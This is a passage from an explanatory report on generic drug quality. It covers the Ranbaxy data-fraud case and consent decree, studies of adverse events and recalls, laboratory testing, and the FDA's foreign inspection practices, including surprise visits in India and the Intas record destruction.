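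The reward cannot explain why Thakur came forward, since by his own account he knew nothing about such rewards until 2007. But it helped him get a lawyer and gave him a reason to keep assisting a case that lasted six more years. Thakur says senior managers commonly knew of the fraud, so many colleagues could have reported it too, but few people would take that risk on their own. Thakur hired guards for his home because he feared for his family's safety.

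In September 2008, three years after Thakur's first letters, the FDA barred imports of 30 generic drugs made at Ranbaxy's Dewas and Paonta Sahib plants. It generally still allowed imports of one other drug, the antiviral ganciclovir, because Ranbaxy was the only US supplier. Eban found that the agency had approved 11 of the 30 drugs after Thakur first contacted it, and that it did not recall stock already in pharmacies. In February 2009 the FDA also stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib until it could establish that the data were sound.

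The case ended on 13 May 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur's first letters. *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, by the lawyers Florence, Luce and colleagues, lists seven counts: one of selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, two of failing to report test failures, and four of making false statements. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, and prosecutors charged no current or former executive.

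Ranbaxy's admissions concern decisions as well as poor records. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* reports that the company knew a batch of Sotret had failed a stability test in January 2003 but kept distributing it in the United States for another 13 months. In 2003 and again in 2005, consultants Ranbaxy had hired warned it of GMP violations.

The $500 million Ranbaxy paid was probably too little to deter a similar company. Ranbaxy and the government agreed that the crimes had earned it $100 million, so the payments were five times the gain. A company comparing that gain with the expected payments would be deterred only if it thought the chance of being caught was at least 20 per cent. The import bar added to the penalty by reducing Ranbaxy's sales. But the agreed gain covered only the criminal conduct, and without Thakur the chance of discovery could have been far below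 20 per cent.

### The bribery scandal of 1989

In an earlier scandal, which became public in 1989, investigators found that several generic drug makers had fabricated data and bribed FDA officials to get their copies approved. The evidence on Ranbaxy points instead to a company deceiving officials who were mostly honest but too trusting.

According to Eban, the FDA responded by requiring three large exhibit batches, an inspection, and bioequivalence tests by an independent company before it approved a generic. Ranbaxy got past all three safeguards. It passed off small batches as large ones and got through the 2004 inspection, and its independent contractor produced the identical results that first alarmed Kumar. The rules gave the FDA more evidence to examine, but a determined company could falsify it.

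The Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992 added a harsher penalty, debarment. The FDA must refuse applications for a period from companies convicted of felonies connected with generic approvals, and must ban convicted individuals from working for drug companies. Florence and colleagues thought Ranbaxy's plea triggered mandatory debarment and exclusion from federal health programmes, but could not tell what this would mean in practice now that a Japanese company, Daiichi Sankyo, owned Ranbaxy. The plea evidently did not stop the Indian parent company from getting approvals, since the FDA approved another of its generics in September 2014. The ban on individuals had no effect because no individual had been convicted.

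### What the consent decree required

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge makes a court order, so a company that breaks it can be held in contempt. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) kept drugs from Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib and Dewas plants out of the United States until the plants complied with GMP. It also required audits of the data behind Ranbaxy's drug applications. The Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Consent Decree Includes Strict Requirements For Auditing Drug Applications* noted that this is unusual in a settlement about manufacturing.

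Ranbaxy had to hire an outside data integrity expert with no other financial ties to it. The expert would interview current and former employees, work out when the false reporting occurred, and identify the managers in charge at the time. Once the FDA accepted the audit plans, the expert would examine each application that contained data from the two plants. If an audit found an untrue statement, Ranbaxy generally had to withdraw the application. It also had to withdraw any application the expert had not finished auditing within four years, so it could not gain by delaying the audits.

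An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. The decree reduced this problem by requiring the expert to send every report to the FDA and the company at the same time, tell the agency about any dispute within 15 days, and meet its officials without Ranbaxy present whenever they asked. After the FDA cleared a plant's data, an outside auditor would return every six months for two years and then annually for at least three more.

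A new Office of Data Reliability inside the company had to check every application before it went to the FDA, and the head of the office had to certify that the data were accurate and complete. Employees got an anonymous hotline. Each new untrue statement could cost the company up to $3 million, with a limit of $30 million a year. Ranbaxy could ask the court to end the decree after five years of continuous compliance.

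These terms had some effect, but the audits, though thorough, did not quickly reform the company. *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that Ranbaxy had withdrawn 27 applications by August 2012. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* shows that the agency used the decree to halt US supplies from two more Indian plants, at Mohali in 2013 and Toansa in 2014. In May 2023, the FDA sent another non-compliance letter about Mohali to Sun Pharma, which had bought Ranbaxy.

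### Thin margins and the race to file first

Ranbaxy had two different financial reasons to cheat. Margins on ordinary generics were thin, and the first company to challenge a patent got 180 days of exclusive sales at very high margins.

Eban reports that the first generic manufacturer can charge up to 80 per cent of the brand price during its six months of exclusivity, after which the price falls to about 5 per cent. At those prices, a company that sold the same number of pills each month would earn as much revenue in those six months as in the next eight years. Conrad and Lutter's price estimates imply that the six months would match nearly a year and a half of later sales in a market with four manufacturers. Either way, a company has a strong reason to file early, and executives used to camp in the FDA's parking lot to be first in line.

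The shortcuts behind the false data in Ranbaxy's US applications fit this explanation well, because skipping the exhibit batches saved time as well as money. Ranbaxy was also the first to apply to copy the blood pressure drug Diovan, in December 2004, soon after Kumar had told the board committee about the fabricated data. Buyers later sued, arguing that Ranbaxy had used flawed applications to block competitors from selling copies of Diovan and two other drugs. Fierce Pharma's *Sun Pharma forks over $485M to settle long-running legal battle* reports the settlement. Sun denied the allegations, so the settlement does not prove that those applications were fraudulent.

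The race to file first explains much less of what happened elsewhere. Ranbaxy invented all its data for Kenya and Peru, which are outside the US exclusivity system. The felony counts also concerned false reports and poor manufacturing for drugs already on sale, after the race to file had ended. The Gold Sheet's *Time Waits for No Lab, Ranbaxy Learns* attributes the refrigerated samples to an overworked laboratory, and FDA officials also found too few laboratory staff and instruments. This looks more like a company underspending on routine quality work, as the thin-margin explanation predicts.

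But Ranbaxy could afford to hire more chemists. Its founding family was among the richest in India, and Daiichi Sankyo spent $4.6 billion to take control of it in 2008. Nobody can tell whether the least profitable drugs had the worst data without knowing each product's profit margin. Other generic manufacturers were also accused of data tampering. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, listed several that received FDA warning letters in 2013, and inspectors later found destroyed documents at another Indian company, Intas. These cases suggest that Ranbaxy was not unique, but they don't show that low prices were the cause, because there is no comparison with brand-name manufacturers.

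The two motives are also connected, because the further the price falls once competitors arrive, the more a company depends on the exclusive months at the start. Six months of sales at 80 per cent of the brand's price would equal eight years of later sales at 5 per cent, but only one year at 40 per cent. Commoditization can therefore encourage fraud even in the most profitable part of the generic business.

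A high margin of this kind also does less to keep a company honest than the premium in Klein and Leffler's theory. Their premium lasts as long as customers trust the seller, whereas the exclusive period goes to whoever files first and lasts six months, however well the company behaves afterwards. A company can lose the period if its fraud is discovered before the drug goes on sale, and Ranbaxy gave up or forfeited several. It kept the most valuable one, for its generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor. The consent decree expressly exempted that application from its audits, and the FDA let Ranbaxy make the drug at a US plant that was not under investigation. Ranbaxy sold $600 million of it in the first six months, more than the 2013 settlement, although much of the revenue from those sales would have gone on costs.

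The chance of being caught fits the pattern of fraud better than either motive does. According to Thakur, a company official said that Ranbaxy took the greatest liberties where regulation was weakest and discovery least likely. The official disputes this account, but the internal findings are consistent with it. In several countries with weak regulators, Ranbaxy ran no tests. In the United States, where someone might ask for the records, it more often ran real tests and lied about the date, the batch or whose drug it had tested.

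## Whether cheaper generic drugs are measurably worse

Ranbaxy's record shows what one generic manufacturer did, but not whether cheap drugs are usually worse than expensive ones. Measuring this is difficult because researchers need to know which factory made each drug, information the FDA treats as confidential, and need evidence of quality that doesn't come from the manufacturer's own records.

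### Serious harm and the country of manufacture

Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, used drug labels to solve the first problem. A public database holds most FDA-approved labels, and the label files include a number that identifies the manufacturing plant. The researchers used each drug's approval number to link its plant to the FDA's adverse event database, which collects reports of harm to people taking a medicine. They counted only events with serious outcomes, such as hospitalisation, disability or death. Ball, a co-author, explained in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025) that they preferred these reports to recalls because a company has some say over whether to recall a drug, whereas people outside the company initiate the reports.

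The researchers matched drugs exactly on active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration, so a metformin tablet could match only another metformin tablet. Ball argues that since matched drugs have equivalent designs, a difference in harm most plausibly comes from how companies made them.

Of the 2,443 drugs in the sample, 1,284 came from emerging economies and 1,159 from advanced ones, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India* reports that India made 93 per cent of the drugs from emerging economies and the United States made 81 per cent of those from advanced ones.

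Drugs made in India had 54 per cent more serious adverse events than their US equivalents. Generics that had been on sale for several years accounted for the whole difference. Noh and colleagues think this is because older drugs face the most pressure to cut costs. Ball said that as a generic ages, its price falls, margins shrink, and companies look for cheaper staff, equipment and ingredients.

### How far to trust the reports

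The number of reports depends on both how safe a drug is and how many people take it. If the Indian versions of a drug sold 1.54 million packs for every million US packs, and were equally safe, they would generate 54 per cent more reports. The Kelley School of Business, where Ball works, says that the study took account of sales volume. The result depends heavily on how well it did so, and good volume data are hard to get even for the government. Companies must tell the FDA each year how much of each drug they made, but the FDA's *FY2025 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* records that in October 2025 the agency had to follow up with 9,571 registrants for their 2024 figures. An error in the volume adjustment could also produce the age pattern, if Indian companies tend to gain market share as a drug gets older.

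The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large manufacturers, called the study "ill-researched". It objects that the database records harm to patients who took a drug without showing that the drug caused it, often holds several reports of the same event, and doesn't count the people who took the drug safely (ThePrint, *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study linking Indian generics*, 2025). Independent researchers who use the database accept much of this. *Safety profiles of methylphenidate, amphetamine, and atomoxetine*, a study of drugs for attention deficit disorder, warns that the reports cannot be used to calculate how often an event occurs, and that public awareness affects how many people file reports.

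Ball replies that random errors would hide a difference between countries rather than create one. This answers some of the objections well, since duplicate reports, for instance, would distort the comparison only if they were more common for Indian drugs. But some errors probably do differ by country, and the reply does not cover those. Dinesh Thakur, the engineer who exposed Ranbaxy, told ThePrint that manufacturers submit a large share of the reports, so the count depends partly on how conscientiously each company passes on what doctors tell it. If badly run companies file fewer reports, the true gap is larger than 54 per cent.

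The study could also misidentify the plant that made a drug. Stephen Byrn, a professor of medicinal chemistry at Purdue University who was not involved in the study, told the Indianapolis Business Journal that an Indian company might have ten sites where it could make a drug and can move production among them. Confusing one site with another matters less when all ten are in India.

The study is reasonable evidence that a difference existed, but 54 per cent is a rough estimate of its size. ScienceAlert quotes the researchers urging the FDA, which has much more detailed data, to find out which part of manufacturing or supply is responsible.

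### Whether low prices explain the difference

An Indian and a US manufacturer of the same older tablet sell to the same US buyers, who mostly choose on price, so a low price cannot by itself explain why the Indian version has more adverse events. Indian companies may earn a wider margin at that price. In a fuller statement carried by Deccan Herald's *Indian generic drugs meet global standards quality not region dependent*, the Alliance attributes Indian companies' low costs to cheaper labour, large automated plants and making their own active ingredients. It objects to any link between cost and quality.

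Something else must differ between the countries, and oversight is the obvious candidate. The FDA usually warned Indian plants of an inspection weeks or months ahead, while it visited US plants unannounced. This fits the theory of the quality-assuring price, in which thin profit margins are most dangerous where poor quality is unlikely to be detected. If this explanation is right, cheap old drugs are a risk mainly when they come from factories that are warned before inspections.

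A drug's age is also an imperfect proxy for its price. In *Written Testimony of John V. Gray*, Gray (2026), who also worked on the study, described earlier research in which he and two colleagues found that drug factories' compliance with the rules tends to decay over time unless something renews attention to quality. Old drugs could therefore become worse just because habits slip. Gray, who spent eight years as an engineer and manager in an FDA-regulated factory, thinks cost pressure makes this more likely. Properly investigating an out-of-range reading delays the batch, so staff are tempted to ignore the reading, and each exception makes the next one easier. The two explanations are hard to separate because prices fall during the same years that habits can slip.

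### More competition, more serious recalls

Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) examined competition more directly in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*. They measured it with the Orange Book, the FDA's list of approved drugs, and compared it with manufacturing recalls over 12 years. The data covered 939 recalls by 64 firms between 2002 and 2014, according to Roddel (2018) in *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry*.

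The FDA generally cannot order a company to recall a drug and can only recommend it. A company has little real choice when a defect could kill or injure someone, but plenty when the problem is a slightly wrong label. Ball and colleagues found that competition had opposite effects on the two:

| Type of recall | Typical problem | Company's discretion | With more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 and Class 2 | Could cause death or medically reversible harm | Low | More recalls |
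| Class 3 | Minor faults, such as small labelling errors | High | Fewer recalls |

Researchers concluded that competition may lead companies both to relax their manufacturing standards and to keep quiet about small problems. If so, a low number of recalls could be a bad sign, because companies might have left many minor faults undisclosed.

The serious recalls have another possible explanation. The FDA tends to be lenient when patients depend on one manufacturer. If a drug has eight suppliers, the agency can press one of them to withdraw a batch without causing a shortage, so competition could increase the number of serious recalls even if quality stayed the same. However, this would not explain why minor recalls become rarer, and the two findings together make the study's explanation more convincing. The study measures the number of competing products, not their prices, so it is only indirect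 evidence about how low prices affect quality.

### What the FDA found when it tested tablets

Laboratory tests avoid most of the problems with reports and recalls. In *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US*, Fisher, Viehmann and colleagues (2020), all FDA staff, analysed 252 samples of immediate-release tablets and capsules, of which 217 were generic and 35 were brand-name. The samples came from 46 firms and contained 17 active ingredients. The agency chose drugs that are hard to make and had a history of recalls or complaints. It took 36 per cent of the samples from Indian factories, although these were only 9 per cent of the sites making finished drugs for the US market.

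All 252 passed both tests. The first required individual tablets to contain between 75 and 125 per cent of the dose on the label. The second, a dissolution test, measured how much of the drug a tablet releases in liquid within a set time.

Factories that passed still differed in consistency. The researchers measured this with an index of how large the gap is between a factory's average result and the legal limit, relative to the spread of its results. A common industrial benchmark is 1.33, which requires the average to be at least four standard deviations from the limit. If the average tablet releases 95 per cent of its drug and the minimum is 80, the standard deviation can be no more than 3.75 percentage points. No group of brand-name drugs scored below 1.60 for dissolution, but some groups of generics from India, Europe, Canada and the United States scored below 1.33.

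Eleven manufacturers had at least one group below the benchmark, and four of them later received FDA warning letters about unreliable data. Over the next three years, manufacturers at or below the median for dissolution reported an average of 2.1 serious quality problems with the sampled products, compared with 0.22 for those above it. So although nothing failed in the study, some manufacturers did worse than others, and this helped to predict later problems. Region was a poor way to identify the weaker manufacturers, since US factories made some generics slightly less consistently than Indian and other Asian factories did.

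The study suggests that the typical generic contains the right dose, but it does not rule out a small failure rate. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, a random sample of 252 would still contain no failures about one time in twelve. The agency also obtained all its samples by the end of 2015, mostly from the manufacturers or at import, and did not test for contaminants.

The FDA has published little comparable testing since. The sampling studies in its report for 2025 cover benzene and two toxic solvents in over-the-counter products, not prescription generics. The overall results from 2022, when 892 of 1,552 samples failed, can't be used to judge ordinary medicines. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of active pharmaceutical ingredients made overseas*, the failures included nearly 600 undeclared drugs and ingredients in shipments, and more than 200 products for Covid-19,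 many of them hand sanitisers. In the agency's drug quality sampling programme, 57 samples passed and 9 failed.

### A contaminant that routine tests did not look for

Nitrosamines are chemicals, many of them known or likely to cause cancer, that can form during manufacture or as a drug breaks down. A tablet can have the right dose and dissolve properly but still contain a harmful trace of one. From 2018, manufacturers recalled many batches of three common blood pressure drugs, valsartan, losartan and irbesartan, because of nitrosamines. By 2022 the FDA had reported recalls of at least 12 million bottles.

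The risk to each patient was small. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the most contaminated valsartan at the highest dose for four years, there would be one extra case of cancer. The European regulator put the risk at one in 3,000. If each of the 12 million bottles held a month's supply, together they would treat 250,000 people for four years. That implies between 31 and 83 extra cancers, even if every bottle was contaminated.

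Chemical tests of drugs revealed contamination that inspections and paperwork had missed. Valisure, a Connecticut company that sells drug testing and certification, found much of it. Its co-founder Clark-Joseph (2026), in *Poisoned Pills*, told a Senate committee that the company's work on the heartburn drug Zantac led to the drug's worldwide withdrawal. He attached an article in which the doctors Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann credit a private laboratory with discoveries that also led to recalls of the diabetes drug metformin. They cite later tests of the attention deficit drug methylphenidate, in which 7 of 15 immediate-release products exceeded the FDA's safety threshold.

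These cases are better evidence of weak detection than of the effects of low prices. Zantac was a brand-name drug, and its molecule was unstable, so a richer manufacturer would not have avoided the problem just by running a cleaner factory. Metformin had passed testing by Fisher and colleagues, but those tests were not designed to find its fault and so revealed little about it.

### Tests for the US military

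The US military has since paid for wider tests. Valisure bought generic versions of essential medicines from wholesalers, tested them for cancer-causing chemicals, toxic metals and bacterial toxins, and measured their dose and dissolution. An expert panel turned the results into a score and a colour, with green for no quality concerns, yellow for some and red for major ones. Other laboratories checked the results that seemed likely to lead to a red rating.

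By June 2026 the project had covered 25 drugs and 359 suppliers, counting a company once for each drug it supplied. It rated 72 per cent of the suppliers green and 15 per cent red, which leaves 13 per cent yellow. Schulman and Kellermann published detailed results for the first 13 drugs, six of which are in the table.

| Drug | Green | Yellow | Red | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium sulfate | 7 | 0 | 0 | None |
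| Vancomycin | 20 | 0 | 1 | Arsenic |
| Metformin | 20 | 7 | 3 | Dimethylformamide, a solvent |
| Potassium chloride | 15 | 3 | 4 | Lead, thallium |
| Atorvastatin | 11 | 3 | 5 | Lead, arsenic, lithium |
| Tacrolimus | 4 | 4 | 4 | Dissolving too fast |
| All 13 drugs | 166 | 27 | 35 | |

Valisure has a financial interest in these results because it sells testing, and Clark-Joseph asked senators to support a bill that would make the military use such scores when buying drugs. The outside panel and the repeat tests provide some protection against bias. Valisure says the scores do not measure clinical effectiveness or compliance with FDA rules, so a red rating does not mean a drug is illegal or has harmed anyone.

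This largely explains how the FDA could pass every sample when Valisure rated 15 per cent of suppliers red. Many of the red ratings concern metals, which the FDA study did not measure. Others concern tablets that dissolve too fast, which the FDA's test could not detect because it set only a minimum for dissolution. The results for metoprolol, a heart drug, are harder to reconcile. Valisure's main concern was slow dissolution, but the FDA's samples all passed. The two sets of samples were bought in different years and may have come from different factories.

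The best support for Valisure's methods comes from tacrolimus, a drug that stops patients from rejecting a transplanted organ. Valisure rated some generic versions red because they dissolved too fast. Clark-Joseph says that after 11 years of complaints, the FDA completed a clinical study that found a generic version was not bioequivalent to the brand.

Valisure also reports no correlation between price and quality, but the published evidence for this is limited. Its summary compares the two only for potassium chloride, and a handful of products rated red is too few to rule out a modest relationship. It cites three earlier studies of other drugs, at least two of which its chief executive, David Light, helped to write. One of these tracked Medicaid prices after the nitrosamine recalls, but did not compare each product's price with its purity. Between early 2018 and early 2021, prices rose by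 7 per cent for the group of blood pressure drugs with recalls and by 13 per cent for a similar group without them, while use of the first group grew faster. Uncontaminated versions were evidently available for little extra money.

### Whether generics work as well in patients

Patients care more about whether a medicine works than about its laboratory score. *Generic versus brand-name drugs used in cardiovascular diseases* combined the results of randomised trials of heart and circulation drugs. In the 52 studies that covered serious adverse events, 5 of 2,134 people taking generics and 3 of 2,136 taking brand-name drugs had an event that the drug might have caused. The difference was not statistically significant. Nobody died, and everyone affected recovered.

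The trials had only eight events, though, too few to rule out a large difference in either direction. The estimated odds of an event were 1.69 times as high with generics, but the range of uncertainty ran from 0.40 to 7.20. The 54 per cent excess that Noh and colleagues found is well within that range. A trial also tests the batches that a company supplies for it, so it is good evidence that a drug can be copied but weaker evidence about what a factory makes ten years later.

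Studies that found generics performing worse have problems of their own. A review by Victor Suarez and colleagues, also attached to Clark-Joseph's testimony, describes one in which cholesterol fell less in patients taking generic atorvastatin than in those taking Lipitor, the original brand. The gap was wider for ordinary generics than for authorised generics, which copy the brand's formulation under licence. This suggests that the drug itself, and not just patients' expectations, contributed to the gap, although people who take brands may differ from those who take generics in other ways.

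The review also describes tests of eight generic drugs for multiple sclerosis, three of which contained less than 90 per cent of the labelled dose. Researchers tested these drugs because patients had relapsed after switching from the brand, so the proportion is weak evidence about generics as a whole. Suarez and colleagues estimate that low-quality generics cost the United States $18.4 billion in 2024, but they assume that 10 per cent of generics are of low quality and extrapolate from a few diseases. Two of Suarez's co-authors, Light and Clark-Joseph, founded Valisure.

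### Why price is a poor guide to quality

Most of these results are consistent with one another if most suppliers make adequate drugs, a minority do not, and all charge roughly the same price. Suppose 20 companies sell the same tablet. Seventeen spend 4 cents making each tablet properly, and three spend 3 cents making it badly. Buyers cannot tell the tablets apart, so every company charges about 5 cents, and the three poor manufacturers keep the extra cent as profit. The average tablet is fine, but buyers cannot use price to identify the bad ones.

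In such a market, an average can hide large differences between suppliers. If 15 per cent of Indian suppliers accounted for all of the 54 per cent excess, and all suppliers sold equal amounts, drugs from that minority would have 4.6 times as many serious events as the rest. Drugs from the other 85 per cent would be as safe as their US equivalents. Avoiding all Indian drugs would then exclude many good suppliers and do nothing about bad ones elsewhere.

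Low prices could still cause low quality even though price and quality are not correlated among companies selling the same drug. The lack of correlation helps a buyer judge whether paying another company more would get a better version of the drug, but the claim about low prices concerns the whole market. When the price of a tablet falls from 20 cents to 5, it falls for all 20 companies. The few that respond by cutting corners may be those with the oldest equipment or the least fear of inspectors, and they would still charge the same as everyone else.

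Many very cheap drugs pass every test, so low prices do not make poor quality inevitable. The findings on older drugs and serious recalls suggest that price pressure makes poor quality more likely, particularly where oversight is weak. But the first relies on a drug's age and the second on the number of competitors, so neither isolates the effect of price. A stronger test would follow the same factories as their prices fell and measure the quality of their drugs.

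Paying every supplier more would therefore be an expensive way to improve quality, since most of the extra money would go to companies that already make good drugs. A buyer with test results could get better drugs at today's prices by switching suppliers, which is why a few large health systems have begun to ask for the results.

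## Factory inspections: what surprise visits found, and why some plants were not closed

Few buyers test the drugs they purchase, so FDA inspections are the main outside check on most factories. How well inspections deter a manufacturer from cutting quality depends on how likely inspectors are to notice and how much the manufacturer loses if they do. Surprise inspections in India have provided new evidence about detection, and a long series of exemptions from import bans has provided new evidence about penalties.

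### What an inspection examines

FDA inspectors mostly examine how a plant makes its drugs. According to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, a routine surveillance visit covers a plant's materials, production, equipment, packaging, laboratory and quality control. Inspectors read records, watch people work and question them, but don't normally test the drugs. The FDA also inspects some plants before it approves a product, partly to check that the application data are genuine, and makes "for-cause" visits after complaints or earlier violations.

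At the end of a visit, inspectors give the managers a list, called a Form 483, of any apparent violations. The FDA then gives the inspection one of three grades. "No action indicated" means the inspectors found nothing significant, and "voluntary action indicated" means the FDA leaves the company to correct the problems itself. The worst grade, "official action indicated", means the problems are serious enough for the FDA to act.

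The agency can send a warning letter in which it threatens enforcement unless the company promptly corrects the violations, or it can recommend a recall of drugs already on sale. It can also put a foreign plant on import alert, which lets officials stop the plant's products at the border and effectively bans them from the US. The plant can still supply other countries.

Reviewers inside the FDA can change the grade an inspector recommends. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) examined foreign surveillance and for-cause inspections between fiscal years 2018 and 2020. Inspectors recommended the worst grade 336 times, and reviewers changed 137 of those, or 41 per cent, to a less severe one. The most common reason was that the company had corrected the problems or proposed an adequate plan to correct them. That is reasonable if the correction works, but a company can write a convincing plan long before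 anyone knows whether the company will follow it.

### Which plants get visits, and which get notice

In January 2024 the FDA had 4,743 drug plants to oversee. It chooses most surveillance visits using a risk score based on the plant, its products and the time since the last inspection. It aims to visit every plant at least once every five years. The table shows GAO's counts of all types of inspection by fiscal year (October to September).

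| Location | Plants, January 2024 | Inspections, 2019 | Inspections, 2021 | Inspections, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 592 | 305 | 9 | 212 |
| China | 487 | 167 | 25 | 90 |
| All foreign countries | 2,763 | 977 | 59 | 621 |
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 306 | 444 |

At the 2023 rate, an Indian plant would get a visit every 2.8 years on average, a US plant every 4.5 years and a Chinese plant every 5.4 years. Some plants were visited more than once, so others would wait longer than the average. The pandemic also left a large backlog. In fiscal 2022, more than 80 per cent of planned surveillance visits were to plants that the FDA had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, up from 30 per cent two years earlier. That left few visits for other plants with high risk scores.

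The bigger difference between countries is how much notice plants get before an inspection. The FDA rarely gives US plants any, but it generally told foreign plants up to 12 weeks ahead, partly because inspectors needed visas and travel arrangements. It also relied on translators supplied by the foreign plants.

Twelve weeks' notice gives a plant time to make real improvements, such as mending a leaking roof, but also to rewrite batch records. GAO describes a Chinese plant where an inspector questioned staff and learned that someone had falsified cleaning reports, batch records and annual product reviews for the inspection.

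The inspection grades showed little sign that advance notice made a difference. Between fiscal 2018 and 2020, 10.7 per cent of foreign inspections and 11.2 per cent of domestic ones ended in the worst grade, although the rate was higher in India and China than in the United States. Either foreign plants were about as good as US ones overall, or the warnings had helped some of them hide their problems.

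### Who pays for inspections

Since 2012, generic manufacturers have helped pay for inspections through fees that add to the FDA's budget for overseeing generic drugs. These fees do not create the same pressure to be lenient that emissions testers face, because a drug company cannot choose its inspector the way a motorist can choose a lenient tester.

Industry fees may still influence what the FDA does first, because the agency promises in return to meet deadlines for reviewing drug applications. By early 2021 it was completing at least 90 per cent of its reviews on time but had postponed most routine surveillance inspections. GAO's *FDA* (2026) found that most of the growth in the agency's funding between fiscal 2008 and 2024 came from industry fees.

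The FDA has also struggled to keep inspectors. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 positions and lost 105, and 37 positions were vacant at the end of that period. Four of the seven inspector posts in its India office and seven of the nine in China were also vacant. Inspectors who leave cite the travel, the pay, the workload and poor training. New recruits usually need two to three years before they can inspect a foreign plant alone. According to MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025), GAO found that about a third of the inspectors lacked the experience to do so.

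Duke Fuqua's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections* reports that the number of days spent on inspections had recovered since the pandemic, but that inspectors were visiting fewer plants, especially abroad. The researchers found no cut in budget or staff that would explain this. A less experienced workforce might explain it if new inspectors take longer or have to travel with a colleague.

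### Surprise visits in India

The FDA first tried surprise visits in India in January 2014, cutting the notice for inspections there to one business day or less. It stopped in August 2015, saying it had no proper protocol or criteria for judging the results. Janet Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, later told a House subcommittee that the idea that unannounced visits were superior was "just a hypothesis", according to the trade publication ISHN. She added that announced inspections had found many problems too.

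Congress then told the FDA to test the hypothesis, and the agency began a pilot programme in India in March 2022. A visit counted as unannounced if the plant had no more than 72 hours' notice, and sometimes it had less than one hour. For announced visits, plants had at least eight weeks' notice. By May 2024 the FDA had begun 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Covid restrictions, visa rules and new espionage laws had slowed the work in China.

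*Preannounced Regulatory Inspections*, a working paper by Wright, Gray, Ball and Noh (2025), uses the pilot's data to compare the results of unannounced visits with those of earlier, announced visits to the same Indian plants. Ball told a Senate committee that the odds of the worst grade were nearly 250 per cent higher when the visit was unannounced.

A 250 per cent rise in the odds multiplies them by 3.5, which raises the probability by a smaller factor. If 10 per cent of announced visits end in the worst grade, which is close to the foreign average before the pilot, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 0.39, or a probability of 28 per cent, for unannounced visits. Announced visits would then have missed nearly two thirds of the plants that deserved the worst grade. Gray gave senators a similar figure in January 2026, saying the FDA was three to four times more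 likely to send a warning letter after an unannounced visit (Awesome Capital, 2026).

### What else changed between the visits

Comparing each plant with itself is a good way to rule out the possibility that the FDA just made its surprise visits to worse factories, but it doesn't account for several other changes over time.

The FDA sent two inspectors on each unannounced visit, for safety, whereas most earlier foreign inspections had only one. It also expected specialists in foreign inspections to do most of the pilot work. Two experienced inspectors would probably find more problems than one inspector would, even on an announced visit.

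The plants may also have become worse. Indian factories went largely uninspected in 2020 and 2021, and Gray found that compliance tends to decline when nothing renews attention to it. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) summarises a study of inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, which concluded that the pause in inspections may have harmed drug quality. If so, the first visit after the pause would have found more problems whether or not the plant was warned.

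Ball did not tell the senators how the FDA chose the plants, which could also have affected the results. If officials picked plants they had recently come to suspect, the worse grades would partly reflect that choice. Even if suspicion played no part, the comparison could mislead if the FDA favoured plants with unusually good results last time, since their next results would tend to be worse anyway.

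The pilot allows a fairer comparison, between announced and unannounced visits made in the same years. Only 20 of the first 114 Indian inspections were announced, too few to show much, but the FDA plans about 250 of each type across the two countries. Until then, surprise visits seem likely to find more, since notice gives a plant time to hide things and inspectors have caught plants doing so, but the 250 per cent figure is much less certain.

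Ball and colleagues also found more serious adverse events linked to Indian plants with announced inspections than to similar US plants with unannounced ones. This adds little evidence about the effect of advance notice, because the two groups of plants are also in different countries.

Even a smaller effect could greatly change the lowest price that keeps a plant honest. In the earlier example, a good unit costs 1.00 to make, a poor one costs 0.80 and interest is 10 per cent. At the 2023 rate, an Indian plant has roughly a 36 per cent chance of a visit each year. If a surprise visit always exposes a cheating plant and an announced visit exposes only 10 in 28, the yearly chance of detection is 36 per cent with surprise visits and about 13 per cent with announced ones. The lowest price that keeps the plant honest is then about 1.06 with surprise visits and 1.15 with announced ones. Surprise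 visits need more inspectors, but without them buyers would have to pay about 8 per cent more for every tablet to keep the plant honest.

### Intas and the cisplatin shortage

The calculation assumes that a plant loses its customers once inspectors expose its problems. But a regulator may hesitate to let that happen when the manufacturer supplies a large share of a drug. Intas Pharmaceuticals, for example, supplied about half of the cisplatin used in the United States.

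FDA inspectors visited an Intas plant in India in late 2022 and found shredded quality records. Schulman and Kellermann, who date the findings to 2023, report that employees had also poured acid over documents to stop inspectors from reading them. Clark-Joseph attached their article to Senate testimony. The destruction does not prove that the drugs were bad, but nobody can verify their quality without the records.

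Intas halted production. Schulman and Kellermann say only one other company was supplying the US market, and cisplatin ran short for months. The inspection succeeded in exposing serious misconduct, but cancer patients suffered much of the harm from the shutdown.

In a November 2023 warning letter quoted in *Testimony of Dinesh S Thakur* (Thakur, 2026), the FDA also accused Intas of an "egregious pattern of altering and recording defect counts". Thakur, the former Ranbaxy engineer, compares the letter with one from 2009 in which the FDA accused Ranbaxy of replacing a failed test result with another one.

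### Too important to fail

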